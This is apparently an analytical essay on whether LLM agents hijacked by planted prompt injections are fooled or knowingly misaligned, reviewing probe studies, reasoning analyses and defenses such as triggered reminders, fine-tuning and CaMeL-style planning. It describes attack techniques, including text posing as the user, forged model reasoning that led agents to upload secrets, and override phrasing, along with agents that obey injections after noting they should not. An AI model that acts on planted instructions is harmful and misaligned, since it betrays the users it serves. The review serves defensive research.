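An agent's written reasoning can leave out what is driving its action. In one of Jia and colleagues' banking runs, the planted text told the agent to change the account's password. In the first half of its reasoning, the agent wrote about searching for last month's bill and wondered whether the user's unclear message was a test, but it didn't mention a password or the planted text. It went on to change the password, and so did all four continuations from that halfway point. Six models that read the first half rated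 compliance with the planted instruction very unlikely. The agent may have mentioned the password in the second half, but the outcome seems to have been settled by then.

An agent can also stay silent about planted text whether or not it follows it. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scrolled through an email and clicked the planted button without writing any reasoning, possibly because the planted text had asked for brief narration. On a different task, it met planted text at every step, never mentioned it, and finished the user's job. We can't tell whether it recognized the planted text in either test. For the same reason, the 196 turns without deliberation can't be counted as cases where the agent failed to recognize planted text.

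When an agent does mention the planted text, the mention alone is weak evidence of what it will do. On the banking tasks where outcomes varied, the agent discussed the instruction early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted. An agent can also discuss an instruction without judging it illegitimate. One agent treated the planted text as a note from the user, went back and forth between that and the original task, and finally redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker.

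The agent's written reasoning may also be false. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what drives its answer. Their own experiment doesn't rule this out, because a false statement can influence what the agent does next as much as a true one. Once Claude has written that a notice is blocking the reviews, it is more likely to click, whatever led it to write that.

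When an agent clearly states that an order is illegitimate and then complies, that is much better evidence than silence, because it is hard to explain how the agent could write this without registering the problem in some sense. Even so, the model might have learned to recite warnings about untrusted content without connecting them to its actions. It might also have recognized the test. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discusses reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded. An agent that calls something an injection but obeys because it thinks no real person can be harmed sees the situation differently from one that believes it is betraying a user.

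A model that reads an agent's reasoning can also misjudge it. Jia and colleagues asked several models to predict from part of an agent's reasoning whether that run would end in compliance, comparing only runs that started from the same point. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the banking tasks after 30% of the reasoning. The researchers estimated that the best possible reader could have scored at least 0.78. GPT-5 and other stronger models usually came much closer to that limit. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-5.4's sorting of the 634 turns, although predicting an action differs from judging whether an agent recognized a risk.

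Outsiders often can't do this kind of analysis because, as Dziemian and colleagues note, the leading companies typically don't show users the raw reasoning. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's own system card, the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor for misalignment.

### Crude, disguised and recognized orders

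Agents sometimes follow crude orders, though less often than disguised ones. Jia and colleagues compared an attack that poses as a message from the user with one that openly tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B complied with the disguised attack in 60% of banking runs and with the open one in 36%. With reasoning, the rates were 38% and 29%. Rashidi found a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini followed a plainly worded instruction in 5 of 20 runs, one that claimed authority in 12, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 15. The samples are too small for these differences to be statistically significant.

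An agent's written reasoning is least informative about the crude, open attack. V was still 0.88 when Qwen3-8B reasoned about this attack, so its reasoning had little effect on the outcome. Jia and colleagues suggest that an instruction openly presented as an override gives the agent little to weigh. The agent may have judged the order illegitimate and obeyed anyway, or it may never have asked whose order it was. Both would be consistent with an early decision.

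The evidence fits the label "missed" fairly well in the disguised case. V fell from 0.91 to 0.66 on the banking tasks when the agent reasoned about the attack that posed as the user, even though it wrote about as much as it did for the open attack. Jia and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that the agent was deliberating between two requests that both seemed to come from its user. The agent that treated the planted text as the user's note is an example. In the competition, the tactic with the highest success rate was imitating the model's own reasoning, which also disguises where an instruction comes from. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those newer models, says that resistance to planted instructions has improved but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization among Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses.

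In at least 156 of the 634 turns, the agent wrote something that showed it recognized the risk, and the attack eventually succeeded. These turns are examples of the recognized case in at least a loose sense. The narrow reading of misalignment also requires the agent to have judged that it should not comply, and nobody has published how many of the 156 meet that standard. The number could also be too low, because an agent that recognized the planted instruction without writing so would be counted among the turns with no deliberation, along with agents that did not recognize it.

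## What agents' internal states reveal about what they know

When an agent's written reasoning does not mention a planted instruction, researchers can instead examine the activations of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their findings seem to conflict. One found a clear sign of an injection in models' activations even when the models obeyed it. The other found that models represent a stranger's planted text as if the user had written it.

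### How researchers train and score a probe

Researchers train a probe on many examples with known answers. For a probe that detects injections, each example is a turn in which the agent is about to write. The answer is 1 if the latest tool output contains a planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers run the model up to that point and record its activations at one layer. Training then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probability the probe outputs matches the known answers as closely as possible. A linear probe can only add up evidence that the activations already contain in a simple form, whereas a more powerful classifier might compute the answer even when they don't.

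The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random exposed turn scores higher than a random clean turn, with ties counted as half. A turn is exposed if the latest tool output contains a planted instruction. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose two exposed turns score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean turns score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The exposed turn scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

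A probe's AUROC depends on the clean turns as much as on the exposed ones, so it can be high simply because the two sets are very different.

### Signs of an injection in eight models

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, a team led from Tsinghua University trained probes to detect this exposure in eight open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The team ran agents on AgentDojo under 92 combinations of workplace, system prompt and attack. They trained the probes on eight combinations and tested them on 16 others in which the workplace, system prompt and attack were all new. A turn counted as exposed whether or not the agent then obeyed the injected instruction.

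The probes' AUROC in each model's best layer was between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions in the activations averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. Only 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909 on Qwen3-8B. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the test combinations. The test attacks were also less new than the design suggests, since two of the four reuse most of the wording of a training attack.

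But the probes also worked well outside these tests. A probe trained on Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks. Another, trained on English text, scored 0.940 on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo, so it wasn't just matching English words.

The probes also worked against adaptive attacks. The researchers had another model rewrite the planted text until the agent obeyed, and collected 500 successful runs each for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The best probes, which were not retrained, scored 0.999 and 0.992 on these runs. In a separate test, the researchers added a sentence telling the model not to represent its awareness of the injection, and the probes scored 1.000 and 0.956. This test is weaker than it sounds because mentioning injections may make the planted text easier to detect. Neither attack was designed to fool the probes.

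The successful rewritten attacks illustrate what the researchers call the *knowledge–action gap*, in which a model obeys an injection even though its internal states carry a sign of it. The sign also exists before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and respect the order of authority. Probes on the base versions of two Qwen models, which hadn't been through that stage, scored 0.964 and 0.945. The researchers conclude that post-training doesn't reliably connect what a model already represents to what it does.

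### Whose voice the text has

Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on passages of neutral web text, putting each passage under five different markers: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. Only the marker varied, so the probes could learn only the traces that markers leave in the activations. Ordinary conversations wouldn't have worked as training data, because the user's text in them has the user marker and also sounds like a user. For each piece of text, a probe gives a probability for every role, and the probability for the user role is the text's "Userness".

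Ye and colleagues then tested the probes on 200 real conversations. Across four models, users' messages had an average Userness of 84% to nearly 100% under the correct marker. Putting the messages under the tool-output marker lowered this only modestly, to between 76% and 88%. The probes were trained on markers alone, yet they responded strongly to style. The researchers infer that models represent "marked as the user's" and "sounds like the user's" in much the same way, and they call this role confusion.

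Role confusion also predicts whether an agent will obey a planted order. Ye and colleagues hid an order to send out a file of secrets in web pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize. They kept the order the same but surrounded it with 212 framings, some of which asserted that the user was speaking. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% when the order's Userness was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

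Userness predicted success even in a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed, so the relationship doesn't exist just because framings that claim to be from the user are better attacks. A rise of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues added a passage of forged reasoning which concluded that the planted order was allowed. Agents then tried to send the secrets in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. Without the forged passage, the rate was 2% or less for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. On average, the role probes gave the forged passages an 84% probability of being the model's own reasoning.

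In tests on chatbots, the quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument the same cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This suggests that the models didn't evaluate the argument as they would a stranger's.

In one example, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then adopted the forged reasoning and uploaded them. It seems to have mistaken that reasoning for its own and been persuaded that the upload was permitted after all. So although this example resembles the recognized case, it is doubtful that the agent acted against its own judgment.

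### Whether the studies conflict

The studies need not conflict, because the exposure probes were trained to detect whether a planted instruction was present, not who it seemed to come from. They could detect an instruction even if the model represented it as the user's, as the role probes suggest models do. Similarly, a clerk who gets a phone call from someone who sounds exactly like the manager and wants money transferred can be certain that a request has come in by phone and still be wrong about who made it.

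The probes also read activations at different points in the text. An exposure probe reads them at a single point just before the agent starts writing, after the model has processed everything, while a role probe reads them at the planted words. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b. Its exposure probe scored 0.977, and in the role study, users' messages under a tool-output marker had a Userness of 88%. Both results can be true of one model, though neither study used both kinds of probe on the same planted text.

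Ye and colleagues overstate their conclusion when they write that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. The wrong marker reduced Userness in gpt-oss-20b from nearly 100% to 88%, so it had some effect on the model's internal state. A different probe, trained on users' messages under correct and incorrect markers, might distinguish the two quite well. Information that one probe doesn't detect may still be present. Their experiments do show that the representation that predicts obedience is easy to manipulate.

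They also distinguish two ways a model can resist an attack. It can correctly perceive where the text came from, or it can recognize a pattern from earlier attacks. An exposure probe could be detecting the familiar pattern. In that case, a model's internal state could show a strong sign of an injection even though the model had mistaken the source of the text.

### Detecting a command or detecting illegitimacy

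If few of the clean turns contained legitimate instructions, an exposure probe could do very well by detecting any command in a tool output. Li and colleagues, who built the AgentDyn benchmark, write that existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, rarely contain benign instructions in outside content. The exceptions, such as a task in which the user tells the agent to follow a landlord's notice, are too few to train a probe to recognize much about legitimacy.

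Many of the clean turns were even easier to tell apart, because a turn also counts as clean if the agent hasn't used a tool yet. Each of the 61,260 runs in the Qwen3-8B data begins with such a turn, so more than a quarter of the about 222,900 clean turns had no tool output to confuse with an attack.

The test on other benchmarks helps a little. AgentDyn supplied 10,862 of its 15,147 examples, and every AgentDyn task contains at least one helpful instruction. But the Tsinghua researchers report only a combined AUROC for the two benchmarks. Suppose that a share *q* of the clean turns contains a helpful instruction, and that a probe always ranks exposed turns above the other clean turns but can't tell planted instructions from helpful ones. Then

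AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

If *q* is 7%, this probe scores 0.965, the same as the real one. AgentDyn's tasks take about seven steps on average, so *q* may well be higher, in which case the real probe must have separated at least some helpful instructions from planted ones. The combined figure alone doesn't show whether it did.

The researchers also tried to find out directly what their probes were detecting. They wrote 128 candidate explanations, 32 of which had nothing to do with injection and served as controls. For each candidate, they started the model's reasoning with a choice between a statement and its opposite, and read off the probability that the model gave to each. They then scored the statement as

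B = √(αγ),

where α is the strength of the rank correlation between the model's belief in the statement and the probe's score. To get γ, they took the AUROC of that belief as a predictor of exposure and rescaled it so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1.

| Model | Best-scoring explanation, paraphrased | Score | Rank of "prompt-injection risk is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | A tool output contains a directive about how to respond | 0.613 | 4 |
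| Qwen3.5-2B | Untrusted content addresses the assistant directly | 0.433 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The input tries to extract the prompt or instructions | 0.591 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | A tool output contains a directive about how to respond | 0.558 | 28 |
| GPT-oss-20B | A tool result appears to contain malicious instructions | 0.482 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.668 | 87 |
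| GLM-5.2 | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.686 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | The model may be about to follow embedded instructions instead of the user's task | 0.706 | 4 |

The top explanation for two of the Qwen models fits a probe that detects commands in tool outputs, legitimate or not. The top explanations for GPT-oss-20B, Gemma, GLM and Kimi come closer to describing illegitimacy. But the ranking doesn't clearly separate the explanations. For Qwen3-8B, the second-best explanation scored almost as well as the first (about 0.60). It was that instructions are embedded in data the model should treat as content, which does include a judgment about authority. Even the top explanation tracked the probe only loosely, with an α of 0.42.

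The method also has to show the model each statement, so a model that agrees that a tool result looks malicious may have formed that view only when asked.

Two other results suggest that the probes mostly detect a feature of the text. The sign was present in the base models, before developers had trained them to treat tool outputs as having no authority. And when Qwen3-8B processed transcripts from other models' agents, its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes did. We'd expect both results if the planted text has a distinctive character that almost any language model registers.

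No probe can distinguish a planted line from a legitimate one in the undetectable case, where the two look the same. The text a model has received determines its activations at the point where the probe reads them, so both lines produce the same activations and get the same score, and the probe's AUROC is 0.5.

A better test of legitimacy would keep the tool output fixed and vary what the user asked for. For example, a file of setup steps has authority if the user says "follow this file" but not if the user says "summarize this file". If a probe could separate these two situations, and also worked on new files and requests, it would be tracking something much closer to legitimacy than to the presence of a command.

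### Shortcuts

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that a high probe score can be misleading. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, on 80 recorded web tasks. They added banners with malicious instructions to some screenshots, and a probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998.

Then they replaced the words with gibberish made from the same characters, in the same position, font and color. The probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots equally well, with an AUROC of 0.998. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish, the AUROC was 0.489, about what guessing would give, so the probe had apparently learned to detect a banner with writing on it.

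The probe may also have learned something about content. It scored the malicious version of the banner higher than the version with a harmless command in 18 of 20 pairs. But there were only five different harmless commands, so this could easily reflect their wording.

The probes did worse when the injection was in text, with an AUROC of 0.771 for instructions in tool outputs. When Li, Fan and Zhuang compared these instructions with harmless tool text of similar length, the probe ranked the harmless text higher in 85% of the test tasks. Someone who used this probe to judge what the model knew would usually get the answer backwards.

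The Tsinghua researchers reply that this critique used a small dataset. With few examples, their own probes also did much better on training data than on new combinations, but the gap narrowed as they added more. This is a good answer to the worry that a probe has memorized peculiarities of its training data, but not to the worry that all the attacks in the benchmark share a feature the probe can use as a shortcut. If every attack contains a command addressed to an assistant and the clean turns almost never do, a probe that only detects such commands will also work on new workplaces and attacks, so the gap will still close.

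The critique is limited to one fairly small model and 20 test tasks, and the model replayed recorded steps instead of acting freely. Li, Fan and Zhuang call any wider application a conjecture. Their experiment identifies the missing comparison, with harmless commands that match the planted ones in position, length and tone, but it doesn't show that the Tsinghua probes rely on shortcuts.

### The case for misalignment

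On the broad reading of "knowingly", an agent is misaligned if it obeys planted text because the text contains a command, provided that a probe could detect that cause in the agent's activations. The Tsinghua results suggest that a probe can, because in an ordinary AgentDojo hijacking it can detect that the latest tool output contains a command, or at least something close to that, and the command is presumably why the agent acted.

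If this argument holds, it applies to many hijackings. The probes worked on all eight models, including Qwen3-8B, the easiest to hijack. They also worked on the rewritten attacks that succeeded, so we can't assume that agents obey only when the sign is missing. And since the sign exists before post-training, developers can't easily claim that their models had nothing to learn from.

The argument is much weaker on the narrow reading, because the probes may detect only that there was an instruction, not that it was illegitimate. A high AUROC also describes how well a probe ranks many turns, not whether the agent knew about the injection in the one incident being labeled. To conclude that it did, an investigator would have to choose a cutoff for the probe's score and accept some false alarms and misses.

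### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

The main objection to this argument is that a probe can read information that the model does not use in its decision. The sign of an injection may be a by-product of processing the text, like the object counts in the final layers of the image models.

Several of the Tsinghua results are consistent with the signal being a by-product. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer for detecting exposure was layer 2 of 32, probably too early for the model to have worked out what to do. The signal also fades as the agent acts, and by the end of the tool call the best probes scored only 0.794 on Qwen3-8B and 0.712 on Qwen3.5-9B. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed scored between 0.825 and 0.891, lower than the 0.959 to 0.976 for detecting exposure.

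Some models may use the sign. Gemma, GLM and Kimi, the three models whose top explanation concerned their own planned response or action, were also hijacked least often. The researchers suggest that linking the sign to planning makes it more useful. But these three are also the largest of the eight models, and may resist attacks better for other reasons.

To find out whether a model uses the sign, researchers would need to weaken or strengthen it inside the model and see whether the agent's obedience changed. The Tsinghua researchers instead used the probe to trigger a warning in the agent's reasoning, which shows that a defender can use the sign but not that the model was already using it on its own.

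If the model doesn't use the sign, it seems wrong to say that the agent knowingly obeyed an intruder. The agent would be like a company whose mailroom stamps a letter "suspicious" but sends the payments clerk only the invoice inside. The company had the information, and we might well blame it for not passing the warning on, but the clerk didn't knowingly pay a fraudster.

The best reply relies on role confusion instead of the sign of exposure. DeepMind's criterion concerns what *caused* the harmful output, and for disguised orders, the planted text's resemblance to the user's voice is a much better candidate. Developers certainly don't want an agent to obey a web page because it sounds like the user. A probe can detect this resemblance inside the model. Attacks succeed more often as it increases, and changing how the order is framed changes both the resemblance and the success rate. In a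 separate test of 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, Ye and colleagues found that the balance between the system and user roles in the model's activations predicted which instruction it would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74.

This reply isn't conclusive, because Ye and colleagues changed the text and not the activations. A new framing might have raised Userness but increased obedience in some other way. Still, their result is considerably closer to causal evidence than the results from the exposure probes, and it makes the broad case for misalignment fairly strong for disguised orders.

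On the narrow reading of "knowingly", role confusion supports calling the agent's action a mistake. If the agent obeys because it represents the planted order as the user's, it isn't knowingly going against anyone. The same measurement therefore supports "misalignment" or "mistake", depending on what "knowingly" means.

Role confusion doesn't explain why an agent would obey an order that it represents as tool output, and such obedience would be much harder to excuse. In the experiment with 1,000 attempts, about 2% of attacks succeeded even where Userness was lowest. Comparing the agents' written reasoning in those runs with the readings from both kinds of probe could help show whether any of them recognized a planted instruction and obeyed it anyway.

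## Which remedies work, and what that says about the label

Testing what stops an agent from obeying a planted instruction can also show why it obeyed. The result matters for the label because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by the remedies they share.

| If hijacking is | DeepMind's main remedies | We should find that |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Vetting users, monitoring their requests, restricting access to dangerous capabilities | Acting against people with bad intentions prevents hijackings |
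| Misalignment | Training and oversight of the model, with monitoring and access limits as a backup | Changing the model's habits helps, even if it learns no new facts about the case |
| A mistake | More capability, more information, or a "shield" that checks actions before they take effect | Smarter or better-informed agents resist |

A remedy can also work without addressing the cause. For example, a shield would block a harmful payment whether the agent was fooled or knew what it was doing, so its success wouldn't be evidence for either explanation. The most informative remedies are those that should work for one cause and fail for another.

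### Acting against the attacker

Banning users or reserving powerful models for vetted customers won't affect someone who plants text in a web page, because that person doesn't need an account with the company that runs the agent.

Some attackers do become users while they develop an attack. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model to write planted text, allowing it up to 260 trial runs against the target for each combination of user task and malicious goal. A provider that saw one account make hundreds of attempts to hijack its own agent could reasonably close the account. But attackers can practice on a different model from the one they plan to attack. Text that Chen and colleagues developed against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano also hijacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 55.8% of runs on one set of tasks but only 1.7% on another. If the practice model is open-weight,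 attackers can run it on their own computers, where no provider sees the attempts.

Monitoring text is more useful than monitoring people. DeepMind's researchers suggest detecting misuse with classifiers, including ones that read a model's activations, and a classifier can examine tool outputs as well as users' requests. They also recommend strengthening society's defenses. For example, a bank that checks new payees protects its customers no matter who wrote the payment instruction. So the label "misuse" correctly places the blame on the attacker, but most of the remedies that come with it don't affect the attacker.

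### A reminder triggered by a probe

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* describes a defense that uses the probes for detecting planted instructions. Each time the agent is about to write, the probe scores the model's activations. If the score is above 0.5, the software begins the agent's reasoning with a few first-person sentences, on that turn and the next three. These sentences state that the agent has just seen untrusted content that "may contain an injected side task" and must not carry out any task from it. They also state that the agent will identify the user's original task, take only facts from the content, and avoid any consequential action the content requests. The agent then continues the reasoning from there.

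The Tsinghua researchers tested six models in eight of the hardest AgentDojo settings and on ordinary tasks without attacks. They compared their triggered reminder with a warning in the system prompt, a reminder attached to every tool result, a general thought about safety at the start of the reasoning, and an always-on version of the triggered reminder. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks completed.

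| Defense | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 34.6% / 92.4% | 44.0% / 70.6% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 38.8% / 72.2% | 3.4% / 92.4% | 26.3% / 65.9% |
| Reminder with every tool result | 18.2% / 68.0% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 15.0% / 66.3% |
| General safety thought | 42.5% / 59.9% | 3.8% / 84.1% | 33.1% / 55.7% |
| Specific reminder, always on | 3.6% / 54.3% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 7.0% / 56.0% |
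| Specific reminder, triggered by the probe | 2.9% / 69.1% | 0.0% / 89.7% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

A plain reminder with each tool result worked almost as well as the probe for Qwen3.5-27B. The warning in the system prompt had little effect on Qwen3-8B, but similar advice at the start of the model's own reasoning had a strong effect.

The always-on reminder made all six models worse at ordinary tasks, most of them by about ten percentage points or more. Triggering it with the probe recovered most of the loss. Five of the six models stayed within four points of their undefended scores, and Qwen3.5-9B lost about six. Each score comes from 291 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

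These drawbacks would probably be greater in real work, where a rule against carrying out any task from tool content would block more helpful instructions than it does on AgentDojo. The researchers also haven't tested the defense against attacks designed to defeat it.

### Did the reminder supply a missing fact?

The reminder contains nothing about the particular case, such as who wrote the text, which sentence was planted or what the attacker wanted. An agent that obeyed because it lacked one of those facts would still lack it after the reminder. Yet attack success on Qwen3-8B fell by more than 90%, which suggests that missing information didn't cause most of these hijackings.

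The reminder can work even when its appearance is no evidence of an attack, which answers the objection that it gives the model information by raising a suspicion. The always-on version appears on every turn, whether or not there is an attack, and still reduced attack success to 3.6% on Qwen3-8B and to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. When a probe triggers the reminder, its appearance is evidence that something is wrong, but that evidence comes from the model's own activations, so the model already contained it.

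A better objection is that blanket caution can prevent harm even when the AI lacks a relevant fact. In DeepMind's funeral example, an instruction never to joke about death would have prevented the tasteless joke, although the AI still wouldn't have known where the user was. An agent told not to carry out any task from tool content might avoid an attack without being able to tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one. But it would also refuse to pay any of the 40 suppliers in the payment document.

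The results on ordinary tasks don't fully answer this objection, because AgentDojo contains so few legitimate instructions. Stronger evidence comes from some of the training experiments, which produced agents that resist planted instructions and still follow helpful ones from the same kind of source.

Even if the objection fails, the reminder's effect doesn't establish that the agents knew they were doing wrong. A pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear may need only a checklist, which contains nothing the pilot hadn't already learned. We would call that lapse a mistake, but DeepMind's researchers attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and a lapse that a reminder can fix doesn't clearly involve either. It is misalignment on the broad reading of "knowingly", because its cause is in the model. The reminder's effect is weaker support for that label on the narrow reading,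 since it is evidence that the agent *could* have recognized the instruction, and the agent may still have missed it.

The failures that remained are more worrying. The Tsinghua researchers ran Qwen3-8B 4,260 times with the defense set at various thresholds. In 108 of those runs, the reminder appeared and the attack still succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice. The attack succeeded even though the agent noted that changing the recipient of a recurring payment was not part of the request, and wrote that it must not act on this "side task". In another, the agent settled on a suitable French restaurant in Paris without mentioning email in its reasoning, then emailed an outside address under the subject line the attacker wanted.

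The landlord case comes close to misalignment even on the narrow reading, because the agent itself wrote that it should not comply. But the researchers had written the opening of its reasoning, so it may have been repeating the warning without connecting it to the tool call.

### Training

Dhouib and colleagues published their RAISED method in October 2026. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, including some that require following legitimate guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes planted instructions for some of the tool outputs. A second copy learns to behave, with the planted text present, as the frozen copy behaved without it. Training minimizes

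L(θ) = E Σᵢ D_KL(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ)),

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's probabilities for the next piece of text given a clean history, and p_θ is the trained copy's probabilities given h′ᵢ, which is either the same history or one with planted text added. The KL divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The model therefore loses nothing by following a tool's legitimate guidance, but it is penalized if planted text changes its behavior.

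On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0% for Gemma and from 11.7% to 0.5% for Nemotron, an open model made by Nvidia. Gemma completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before (83.5%, down from 84.5%), and under attack it completed 80.5% of users' tasks, up from 64.0%. Gemma also continued to follow the helpful outside instructions in AgentDyn, which it would not have done if it had only learned to distrust all outside instructions. The tool outputs and the user's request must therefore usually have contained enough information to distinguish planted instructions from legitimate ones.

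Dhouib and colleagues also tested two ways of emphasizing information the agent already has. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered Gemma's attack success rate only from 39.5% to 34.1% on AgentDojo, and slightly raised it on AgentDyn. "Spotlighting", which marks outside text more conspicuously, raised Gemma's rate to 43.9% on AgentDojo and made almost no difference to Nemotron's. If these agents had been hijacked because they didn't know what the user wanted or which text came from outside, these measures should have helped more.

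The training results favor "misalignment" on the broad reading. Training changed how the model responded to commands in tool outputs, but it taught the model nothing about the test cases and barely changed Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (75.1 before, 75.2 after). Someone who prefers "mistake" could reply that noticing a planted instruction is a skill, and that training made the model better at it.

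The other method published that month tests this reply. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plant instructions in records of successful tasks and sample what the agent would do at each step. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then writes reasoning that restates the user's goal, identifies the planted instruction, and compares the correct action with the agent's proposed actions and their likely consequences. They fine-tune the agent on this reasoning and the correct action. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 16.97% to 1.05% on Qwen3-8B and from 7.59% to 1.26% on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 60.8% to 51.6%, while Llama's rose from 27.8% to 37.1%.

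Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B that restated the goal and identified the planted instruction but didn't compare actions. Against an attacker that adapted to each model, the attack success rate was 65.0% for this version, 60.0% for a version trained without any of the reasoning, and 17.0% for the full method. Practice at identifying planted instructions therefore had no measurable benefit unless the model also learned to connect what it identified with what it did next. This result is hard to explain if the only problem was a failure to notice the instructions, but it comes from one experiment on one small model.

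Much of the protection also depended on the model writing out its reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off in the fully trained Qwen3-8B, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the rate before training.

Training hasn't solved the problem, since a model can learn to resist the attacks it has seen without learning whose instructions to follow. Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. An adaptive attack on Wang and colleagues' model succeeded 17.0% of the time, far above the model's rate on AgentDojo, although the two tests differ. Chen and colleagues attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist injection, on a set of hard AgentDojo tasks. Their learned attack succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.1% for standard attacks.

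### Fixing the plan before reading

Other defenses leave the model as it is and limit what planted text can influence. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. For the travel-note request, a design of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the coordinator's newest email, extracts the arrival time and adds it to the note.
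2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads the email and returns the arrival time. This model has no tools, so it can't forward anything even if it obeys the footer.
4. The software records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the rules allow a value from that source to be used in that way.

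The footer could still make the second model return a false arrival time, but it can't add a step that forwards the note.

How much this defense hurts performance depends on how much of the task the planner can foresee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. On a harder test in *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026), CaMeL kept attack success between about 1% and 2%, but agents using it seem to have completed only about 13% of their tasks, even with no attack under way. *ActGuard* (2026) also found that agents did far worse with one plan fixed at the start than with a plan made step by step. An agent can't plan ahead to log in at a checkout page if it only finds out from that page that a login is required.

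Several newer defenses are designed to preserve some flexibility. DRIFT, as *CausalArmor* (2026) describes it, derives a plan and a set of constraints from the user's request, enforces them on each turn, and removes suspected injections from tool outputs. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses additional model calls to compare the agent's proposed actions with the plan of a separate planner that never sees untrusted text. *CausalArmor* describes a common "over-defense dilemma" in which defenses that bring attack success close to zero often do so with compute-intensive checks that run all the time, slowing the agent and interfering with its ordinary work. Its solution is to run the intensive check only when outside text appears to be driving an action, much as the Tsinghua probe is used to determine when a reminder is needed.

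These designs may be the most dependable protection available for agents with access to money or private files. But they are weak evidence about the label, because the model that reads the email is as easy to fool as before, and the designs would work equally well if it recognized the footer as an intrusion and tried to obey it anyway. They also don't help with the payment document unless a rule restricts who can be paid, because the user's own plan is to pay whoever the document lists.

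### Asking before acting

Chen and colleagues found another defense by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which disrupted their experiment because AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive operations may be an effective defense, separate from filtering text or training models to reject injections.

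They didn't measure how well this works. As with the payment document, that depends on how often the agent asks and whether the user can tell that a proposed action is wrong.

Confirmation is the only one of these remedies that can give the agent a fact it didn't have, so it should help most when the agent is missing information. But it would also stop an agent that had recognized the planted instruction and was about to obey it anyway, if the agent described the action honestly. A drop in hijackings after developers introduce confirmation is therefore compatible with either label.

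### Whether more capable models resist better

DeepMind's researchers expect more capable AI systems to make fewer mistakes. If hijacking is a mistake in their sense, agents should become harder to hijack as models improve, even without special training.

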